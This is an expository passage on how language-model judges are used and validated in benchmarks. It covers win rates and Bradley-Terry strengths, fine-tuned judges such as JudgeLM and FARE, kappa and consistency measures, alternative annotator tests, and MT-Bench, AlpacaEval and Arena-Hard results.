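If the judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect, the benchmark score is usually accuracy, the share of scored answers marked correct. For rubrics and numerical scales, evaluators usually average the scores over all the questions.

Pairwise comparisons give a win rate, which depends on how the evaluator counts ties. In the ExpertPrompting comparison from the previous section, 28.5% of the verdicts were ties. The win rate of the expert-prompted answers is 48.5% if ties count as losses, 62.8% if each counts as half a win, and 67.8% if the evaluator leaves them out.

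A win rate also depends on the opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, corrects for this by giving each model $i$ a strength $b_i$. The probability that it beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(b_i - b_j))}$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, the formula gives A a lead of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. If B beats C in 60%, B leads C by $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. A's lead over C should then be about 1.50, so A should beat C about 82% of the time, even if the judge has never compared them.

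With real data, no set of strengths will match every win percentage exactly, so a program finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the evaluator can set any one model's strength to zero. Many leaderboards convert the strengths to chess's Elo scale, where A's lead of 1.10 over B becomes about 191 points.

This method can rank many models without testing every pair, but it assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength. It therefore can't represent a cycle in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, or show that one model is better at poetry and another at math. If the judge has a consistent bias, the estimated strengths will include that bias.

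### Prompted judges and fine-tuned judges

Most of the judges described so far are general-purpose models that follow written grading instructions. Developers can also fine-tune a judge, which means training a model further on examples of grading.

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained versions of the Vicuna chatbot on 100,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had graded. JudgeLM writes its two scores first and explains them only if necessary, which saves time. The smallest version graded 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 processors. Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, and note that people agreed with one another at most 82% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' study. But JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's grades, and copying GPT-4's mistakes would also increase its agreement with GPT-4.

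The training format also mattered. Judges trained without reference answers did poorly when given one, and vice versa. Mixing both kinds of examples in training reduced the problem.

*Prometheus* (2023), a judge based on Meta's Llama 2, lets the evaluator supply the grading standard. Its prompt includes a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means for one criterion and a reference answer that deserves a score of 5. The judge writes feedback and then gives a whole-number score.

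In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples of five grading tasks. They point out that developers of other recent fine-tuned judges have typically used a small amount of data for a single task. The table compares FARE with prompted models on JudgeBench and on When2Call, which tests judgements about the use of software tools. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

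| Judge | Type | JudgeBench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | fine-tuned | 55.7 | 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | prompted | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| FARE-20B | fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20B | 64.3 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | prompted | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 | prompted | 84.9 | 75.8 |

Fine-tuning improved gpt-oss-20B on both tests. On JudgeBench, which requires a lot of reasoning and knowledge, fine-tuning helped much less than using GPT-5 instead. On the tool-use test, even the smallest fine-tuned judge did better than GPT-5.

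In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on discussions in which several models graded a pair of answers and argued about their disagreements. The trained judge writes out such a discussion by itself. It picked the better answer in 74.5% of JudgeBench pairs, and in 68.0% when it had to be right with the answers shown in both orders. It beat open models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the main comparison left out leading closed models such as GPT-5.

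Qian and colleagues also found that other specialized judges didn't consistently beat general models. Skywork-Critic-70B, for example, scored slightly higher than a general reasoning model of the same size on RewardBench, an older test of judges, but slightly lower on JudgeBench.

The judge from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* scores 88.3 on JudgeBench, which suggests that fine-tuned judges can now also do well on difficult comparisons. Studies count JudgeBench results differently, so it is hard to say whether this judge is better than GPT-5. Its developers built it for a model that focuses on Indian languages but have not checked it against the preferences of people who speak them.

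A fine-tuned judge makes the most sense when an evaluator has a huge number of similar answers to grade, wants to keep the data private, or needs the judge to stay exactly the same for years. For a new or varied test, a strong general-purpose model is usually the safer choice.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

A judge's accuracy can depend on what it reasons about before giving its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the standard prompt, which already asked for a short explanation before the verdict, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before looking for mistakes, it accepted a wrong answer in 6.

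Many newer models are trained to reason at length, and some let the user turn reasoning off, which allows a cleaner comparison of the same model with and without it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. With reasoning on, they were about 10 percentage points more accurate and used less than twice as much computation. Adding worked examples to the prompt instead helped less and used more than eight times as much computation.

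The effect of reasoning varies widely between subjects, which the average doesn't show. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks and found the largest gains in math and coding. Reasoning helped little with questions about safety and knowledge, and sometimes made the verdicts worse. In the individual cases the paper examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to check a series of steps, but could hurt when it led the judge to consider irrelevant details.

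Wang and colleagues found that judges' scores were often less accurate when the judges wrote a brief explanation first. With the probability-weighted average, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. After writing an explanation, a judge tends to put most of its probability on one score, so the average adds little information beyond the most likely score. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, the spread of its scores was less than half as large if it explained itself first.

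By contrast, explanations usually helped when the judge had to name the better of two answers, and some small judges depended on them. On one test, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a successor to Prometheus, fell from 75% to 33% without an explanation.

These findings don't really contradict the Qwen3 results, because the models Wang and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote only a short explanation, which is a poor substitute for checking each step of a solution. Apart from accuracy, reasoning can also improve a judge's consistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they had to answer immediately, but a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly on difficult comparisons.

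Developers can also train a judge to reason specifically about grading. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama for reaching the right verdict after reasoning. The model learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers it was grading, and its JudgeBench score rose from 48.6 to 60.0. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, scored 68.9 without training specifically as a judge. J1's training taught reasoning and grading together, so its improvement may come partly from practice at grading.

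For an answer like the one about summer, reasoning is probably worth the extra computation, because the judge has to detect that a correct explanation ends with a false one. A verdict without reasoning may be enough to check whether "Peking" matches "Beijing". Zhang and colleagues built a system that decides for each comparison whether the judge should reason, and it was more accurate for a given budget than the alternatives they tested.

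## How can one tell whether a judge is reliable?

A judge can be reliable in three senses. Agreement is how often its verdicts match people's. Consistency is how often it repeats its verdict when it grades the same answer again or when the evaluator rewords the prompt. Validity is whether its verdicts measure what the benchmark claims to measure, such as whether an answer is correct, not just whether it sounds confident.

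A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a judge passes every answer to the question about summer that mentions the tilt of Earth's axis. It will give the same answer the same grade every time, and it may agree with a teacher on most answers, because most people who mention the tilt understand it. But it will also pass the answer from the previous section, which ends by claiming that the Sun is closer in summer.

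Checking a judge against human labels can miss this kind of problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), grading methods that ignored the quality being graded still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so agreement in that range is very weak evidence that a judge detects the quality at all.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict, can look impressive when most answers deserve the same verdict. For example, a judge and an expert might each accept 90 of 100 answers and agree on 88.

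| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 84 | 6 |
| Expert rejects | 6 | 4 |

The judge rejected only 4 of the 10 answers that the expert rejected. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the expert more often, on 90% of answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

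Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the chance agreement. If each grader accepted 90% of answers at random, both would accept an answer $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time and both would reject it $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then $(0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.33$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that accepts everything would get.

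Kappa still depends on the mix of answers. A judge that grades 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are right, but 0.59 if nine in ten are. Comparing kappas from different benchmarks can therefore be misleading. Some researchers prefer Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the two graders' average acceptance rate. (In the example above it is also 0.33.)

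In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured both percent agreement and kappa for 21 judges, using about 541,000 verdicts. One of their three benchmarks was MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot comparisons with human votes. The judges matched 79% to 85% of the human verdicts there, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that percent agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad ones.

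That conclusion is right in general, but chance can't explain the whole gap. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. With 85% agreement, that gives a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. This is probably because their percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while their kappas seem to include them. If so, much of the gap comes from judges and people disagreeing about ties. On RewardBench, where one answer is always better, the average gap was only 10 points.

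The choice of benchmark also changed which judges looked best. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The labels in MT-Bench show which answers people preferred, while those in JudgeBench show which are correct, so a judge can predict preferences fairly well and still be poor at finding errors. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least one benchmark of each type.

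### Consistency across runs and prompts

To measure consistency, an evaluator gives the judge the same comparison several times and counts how often the verdict changes. A consistent judge can still be useless, since one that always picked the first answer would never change its verdict. When Norman and colleagues ran this test with the temperature at zero, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But when they showed it every pair in both orders, one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, whereas without position bias each would have won half. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29.

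Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found something similar with newer models. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and had five judges regrade 4,000 of the comparisons in both orders. The judges then graded 500 of these two more times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same overall verdict all three times on all 500, and GPT-6 Luna did so on 81%. Yet even Gemini's kappa with the human votes was only 0.30.

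Consistency can also vary a lot from question to question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. For the median pair, the rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for about a quarter of the pairs it was more than 20%. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than in most evaluations. The order of the answers varied at random, so some of the inconsistency may reflect position bias.

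Yagubyan then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. The test had only ten questions, but it shows why evaluators should try several wordings as well as several runs.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the result more stable. On average, Yagubyan needed 11 runs for their majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching that of all 50 runs. Repetition can't fix a consistent error, though. If a judge prefers the wrong answer in 80% of runs, the majority vote of 11 runs will almost always be wrong.

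### Ranking models and grading answers

Like BLEU and ROUGE, a judge can misgrade many answers and still rank models correctly, as long as it makes mistakes at similar rates for every model. Suppose three models answer 80%, 60% and 40% of the questions correctly, and a judge misgrades 15% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. The models will score about 71%, 57% and 43%, so the ranking is still correct. But if the weakest model writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers, its score rises to 58% and it overtakes the second model.

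A judge can misgrade individual answers with little effect on how it ranks models. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen graders with people on 400 trivia questions answered by nine models. Mistral 7B's agreement with people on individual answers was only 0.66, measured by Scott's pi, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A simple rule that accepted any answer containing a reference answer did about equally well. The paper compares such graders to a strict teacher who marks everyone down but still puts the students in the right order.

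The scores themselves were less trustworthy. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. This can happen when nearly all of a judge's mistakes go in the same direction. Mistakes split evenly between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out in the total.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports a similar pattern on math problems, where judges could consistently tell which model was better even though about 20% of their individual verdicts were wrong. But the nine models in the trivia study differed widely in ability, which made them easy to rank. Models that are close in ability, or that differ in style as well as ability, are much harder to rank.

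In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, language-model judges agreed with people on individual results about as well as in earlier research. But they placed every system based on a language model above reference rankings that people had rated higher. The judges' errors evidently favored one type of system, which an average agreement figure can't show.

Han and Kim predicted that judges would rank nine chatbots much as human voters did, despite disagreeing with them on individual comparisons. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The median judge scored 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8 they had set in advance. The best two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.89, ordering 34 of the 36 pairs as the voters did. GPT-6 Luna scored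 0.17, matching the voters on 21 pairs, while random guessing would match on about 18.

An evaluator without human votes might try to catch a bad judge by adding a second one. Human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of models. Haiku and Gemini each picked 22 of these winners alone, and their shared conclusions were right on the same 22, so the second judge added nothing. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only 8 pairs. An evaluator without the votes could not have known which of these two cases applied.

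The same caution applies to *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal tasks in which four judges ranked the candidate models almost identically. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks, but all four could share a bias.

Developers who use a judge to train a model may also care more about relative scores than about individual verdicts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using judges' verdicts as rewards. They compared a judge that marked each criterion true or false with one that rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. The training method relies on score differences between answers to the same question, and ratings produced fewer ties.

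Many of the gains were small, and the comparison relied on three larger language models, which supplied the "correct" verdicts by majority vote. One of them also graded the trained models. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a judge's usefulness in training as evidence that it can accurately measure what a model can do.

### How much agreement varies between tasks

The broadest comparison with human graders is JUDGE-BENCH, which Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They collected 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already graded, and gave 11 models the same instructions as the human graders wherever possible. GPT-4o's agreement with people averaged a kappa of 0.28 on tasks with categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and a rank correlation of 0.50 on tasks with numerical ratings.

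These averages hide large differences between tests. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on one test of whether answers followed instructions, but −0.24 on a test of safety in conversations, which is worse than chance. Some of the safety scores were low because models refused to grade and the researchers replaced invalid replies with random verdicts.

For some datasets, the researchers also estimated how well a single person agreed with the combined human verdict, which gives a more realistic target than a perfect score of 1. On a test of whether summaries were factually consistent, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.72 and a single person's was 0.74. For English-to-German translations from 2020, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.63 and a single person's was 0.81.

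The instruction-following test also had an adversarial version, with answers designed to mislead judges. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on the ordinary version to 0.58 on the adversarial one, and that of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model, fell from 0.72 to 0.20. Mixtral had probably relied on surface features that usually accompany a good answer. The adversarial version is a useful check on validity because the two judges' kappas were much closer on the ordinary version.

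All the models agreed with people more closely on text written by humans than on text written by machines. This is a concern for capability evaluations, where judges grade machine-written answers, although the two groups of datasets also contained different tasks. The models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than how much they vary. Because of that variation, Bavaresco and colleagues, like NAAIMES, want evaluators to check a judge on each task.

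*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, gives a more favorable picture of judges with detailed rubrics. It compared judges' scores with experts' scores on student essays, biology questions, computer tasks that involved ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. It measured the average distance between the two scores as a share of the scale. Non-experts graded some of the essays and all of the biology answers.

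| Benchmark | Average error of GPT-4.1 with one rubric prompt | Average error of non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13% | 16% |
| Biology questions | 12% | 19% |
| DNA-ordering tasks | 4% | not tested |
| Harmful requests | 10% | not tested |

The judge's advantage on the biology questions was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences between individual graders. Each comparison involved only three non-experts, which is too few to conclude much about non-experts in general. Dev and colleagues estimate that the judge cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

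More elaborate methods usually didn't help. The researchers tried having a model rewrite the rubric, splitting it into weighted criteria, and optimizing the prompt automatically with artificial examples. On the harmful requests, the optimized prompt raised GPT-4.1's error from 10% to 47%. They suspect the prompt had adapted too closely to those examples.

Average error has a similar weakness to percent agreement. If most essays deserve a middling score, a judge that gives every essay that score will have a fairly small error. The researchers ran each method only once, at temperature zero, so their results are evidence of accuracy but not of consistency.

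### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, since an agreement figure doesn't show this. The test checks whether the judge represents a group of human graders (the "annotators") about as well as a member of that group does.

1. At least three people grade the same sample, typically 50 to 100 items, and the judge grades it too.
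2. The evaluator sets one person aside and, for each item, compares that person's verdict and the judge's verdict with those of the remaining people. Whichever matches more of them is closer, and the two can tie.
3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge, $\rho^h$. Ties count toward both.
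4. A statistical test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

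Suppose that an expert and the judge tie on 60 of 100 items, the judge is closer on 17, and the expert is closer on 23. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.77 and $\rho^h$ is 0.83. The expert did slightly better, but the difference of 0.06 is well within the allowance of 0.2, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.015. If the results for the other experts are similar, the judge passes. A judge can therefore pass without being better than a typical member of the group, as long as it is not much worse.

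Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, nearly all of the models passed on four datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of graded summaries. Two models passed on SummEval when the prompt included four worked examples. The MT-Bench result is hard to interpret because each comparison had only about two expert grades. The experts agreed 66% of the time, and even a good judge will struggle to pass when experts disagree that often.

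The original test requires the same people to grade all the items, which is often impractical. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), Omar, Dror and colleagues remove this requirement. They draw at least three human grades for each item, replace one with the judge's, and measure how much agreement among the grades changes. By default, the judge passes if it is clear that disagreement has grown by no more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each judge used its best prompt. The test often needed only about 100 items.

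Both tests treat the human group as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test for categories always predicts the majority verdict. If the majority is wrong about an answer, a judge that grades it correctly scores worse. The tests therefore suit preferences, but for factual correctness they are only as reliable as the human graders.

### When the human labels are wrong or disagree

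Critics of agreement figures point out that human labels contain mistakes too. These mistakes can make a judge look worse or better than it is. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will agree with only 90% of them. A judge that is right 90% of the time will agree with about 82% of the labels if its mistakes are unrelated to the human ones and there are only two possible verdicts. But if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the people, it will agree with all the labels.

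A second human grader helps to show how much agreement is realistic. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three people graded each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between two people was 0.80. Of the 54 judges tested, 36 had scores that correlated strongly with the human scores, but only 27 of these also had a human-like kappa. A judge that is always a little too harsh can still correlate strongly with people, because its scores rise and fall with theirs.

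Han and Kim's figures are harder to interpret because each comparison had just one vote. In the comparisons where none of three judges called a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been unrelated, this would have happened only 3.5% of the time. The excess could come from a bias the judges share or from odd votes that any careful grader would reject. When Han and Kim combined many votes for each pair of models, these three judges shared only one wrong conclusion, which suggests that odd votes explain much of the excess.

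Human graders sometimes disagree because more than one verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish this from careless mistakes and from the effect of forcing graders to choose one verdict. Suppose a person and a judge both think a comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic. If each has to pick one, they may pick differently, and the evaluator will record an error even though they have the same view.

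Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, and the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable verdicts.

When experts disagree, the evaluator can therefore compare the judge with all of their verdicts. If 60% of experts prefer one answer and 40% the other, a judge that picks either one has not made a clear mistake, but over many such cases its choices should lean the same way as the experts'. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only if human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale like kappa's, because below that people share too little opinion for a judge to represent. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group, such as one profession, and suggest running the test separately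 for each group that matters.

When experts disagree about a factual question, it is better to find out why. They may have read the question differently, or one of them may have missed an error, as the human grader in the astronomy course did. An evaluator can also include answers whose correctness doesn't depend on opinion, such as calculations that a program can check, or pairs of answers that differ in one important detail. Even if a judge agrees with people on everything else, it has failed if it gives the same grade to "He never graduated from the university" and "He graduated from the university."

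## How closely did Zheng et al. find that judges match people?

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure excludes ties, and the chatbots compared were of very unequal quality.

### The human votes

Zheng and colleagues wrote a test of 80 questions called MT-Bench, with ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, math, coding, STEM subjects, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a new version in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

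Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude, and the small open models Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call these people experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers, but they didn't necessarily know the subject of each question. The voters earned $20 for 20 questions, or roughly $35 an hour, which implies that they read four answers and voted twice in less than two minutes per question.

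The other votes came from the public website Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors can pick the better answer, call a tie or mark both answers as bad, and that they see the models' names only after voting. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the roughly 30,000 votes from the site's first month. Visitors ask their own questions, so these votes are more realistic than votes on 80 fixed questions. But each pair of answers has only one vote, so we can't tell from the Arena data how often two people would agree.

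### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 every pair of answers in both orders. If its verdict changed when the answers swapped places, they counted the result as a tie. They calculated agreement first using only the comparisons in which both graders picked a winner, and then using all of them.

| Graders | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench first turn | 85% | 66% |
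| Two people, MT-Bench first turn | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench second turn | 85% | 66% |
| Two people, MT-Bench second turn | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 87% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 83% | 54% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 33% |

The 85% figure covers only the 859 of 1,343 first-turn comparisons in which GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, so it leaves out more than a third of the data. These counts imply that they picked opposite winners in about 10% of all comparisons, and that only one of them picked a winner in another 24%. For two people, the shares were 13% and 24%. Most of the disagreement between GPT-4 and people was therefore about whether one answer was better at all.

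Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 was only 4 points behind GPT-4 without ties, but 10 points behind with them. GPT-3.5's verdicts depended more on the order of the answers, so more of them became ties, and leaving out ties excluded nearly half of its comparisons.

Correcting for chance with the kappa formula turns 85% into 0.70 and 66% into 0.49. The lower value is close to the 0.48 that Norman and colleagues reported for a judge with 85% agreement on the same benchmark. This supports the previous section's explanation that ties cause much of the gap between their two measures.

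### Is GPT-4 as good as a person?

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, even if it is no better than a person. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

They therefore also calculated how often one person's vote matched the majority, which is the highest agreement with individual people that any judge could reach. On the first turn, this was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% without ties is about halfway between the human figure and this limit, but its 66% with ties is much closer to the human figure. No real judge could be expected to reach the limit, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, and a typical comparison had only about two votes.

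When a person's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, the voting page sometimes showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called GPT-4's judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of these changes were probably corrections, but it is hard to say how many, because GPT-4 writes persuasively and Zheng and colleagues didn't report testing whether an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict would also change people's votes.

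Researchers still compare results on other tasks with these human figures. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, compares its judges' agreement with the 63% and 81% from MT-Bench. But how often people agree depends heavily on what they are comparing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which had 288 online participants compare arguments, two people agreed only 56% of the time, and the judge matched the majority in 72% of cases.

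### Models of similar quality

The 85% figure is an average over very different pairs of models. With ties left out, agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. GPT-4's answers are easy to tell from those of LLaMA-13B, which wasn't trained as a chatbot.

The 70% figure is more relevant to people who evaluate the newest models, because they usually want to compare similar ones. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55% of comparisons, and a judge matches 70% of the votes for each model. The judge will then prefer A in $0.55 \times 0.7 + 0.45 \times 0.3 = 52\%$ of comparisons. An evaluator needs about 380 comparisons to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split with 95% confidence, but about 2,400 to distinguish a 52% win rate. Even with that many comparisons, the result could be reversed if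 the judge slightly prefers B's style.

Some of the disagreement may not be due to the judge, since people probably also disagree with each other more about similar models. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found this pattern among LM judges, which agreed with one another most often on unequal pairs, such as Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, and least often on two Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters.

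### Preference and knowledge

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict which chat answer people would prefer, not whether it could recognize a correct one. In their opening example, a user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B wrote three repetitive lines about the money supply. Vicuna-13B gave three clear examples, and GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, calling it "relevant and accurate".

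Most people would probably prefer Vicuna's answer too. But its first example claims that mortgage rates may go up when the Fed buys bonds. These purchases usually push bond prices up and interest rates down.

The paper's training experiments show the same distinction on a larger scale. Training on about 3,000 conversations was enough to more than double the score GPT-4 gave a small LLaMA model, but it had little effect on the model's MMLU score. Zheng and colleagues also tried training on much more text.

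| Model | Training text added (tokens) | MT-Bench, out of 10 | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 4.53 | 48.1 |

Using 77 times as much text raised the MMLU score by another 10 points but barely changed the MT-Bench score. Alpaca-13B had the highest MMLU score of the four, but GPT-4 rated its answers well below those of both Vicuna models.

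Zheng and colleagues had selected conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the replies, so the small model was learning to write like its judge. The improvement was partly real, since a model that responds to the question is more useful than one that repeats itself. But anyone who took the MT-Bench score as a measure of knowledge would badly overestimate what the model had learned. Zheng and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test.

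### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

MT-Bench soon became too easy to show which of the best models was better. GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, which left little room for better models to score higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to be statistically reliable. The problem was worse because MT-Bench had only 80 questions, so a few lucky answers could noticeably change a model's average.

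AlpacaEval, another early benchmark, has 805 instructions and no follow-ups. GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the candidate model's answers with its own answer to the same instruction and gives the probability that it prefers the candidate's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). Correcting for answer length raised the correlation between the resulting ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

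Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard to separate strong models. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and sorted them into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific, requiring specialist knowledge, or having several parts. They dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with a low average, then took two prompts from each of 250 topics. To grade an answer, GPT-4 Turbo first writes its own solution, then compares the answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, with the two answers presented in both orders. Testing a model costs about $20.

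The comparison of the benchmarks used 20 leading models, which form 190 pairs. A benchmark separates a pair if the two models' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Benchmark | Pairs separated | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 0.90 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 83.2% | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 0.93 |

All three ranked the models in roughly the same order as human voters did, but MT-Bench's margins of error were so wide that it clearly separated only 43 of the 190 pairs.

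A judge can separate models clearly without ranking them correctly. When Li and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus as the judge for Arena-Hard, it still separated 84% of the pairs, but its correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.77.

Arena-Hard soon needed an update. Version 2.0 has 750 prompts and compares answers with those of newer models: o3-mini for difficult problems and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for running several of these benchmarks with any judge, shows why stronger opponents were necessary. A score of 0.5 means that the judge rates a model equal to the baseline. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 0.85 on MT-Bench and 0.81 on the original Arena-Hard, but 0.50 on version 2.0.

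Lushtaku and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5 models ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval and both versions of Arena-Hard, scores rose clearly with each increase in size. MT-Bench and m-Arena-Hard, a version of Arena-Hard translated into 23 languages, separated the sizes less cleanly.

### Newer judges and newer models

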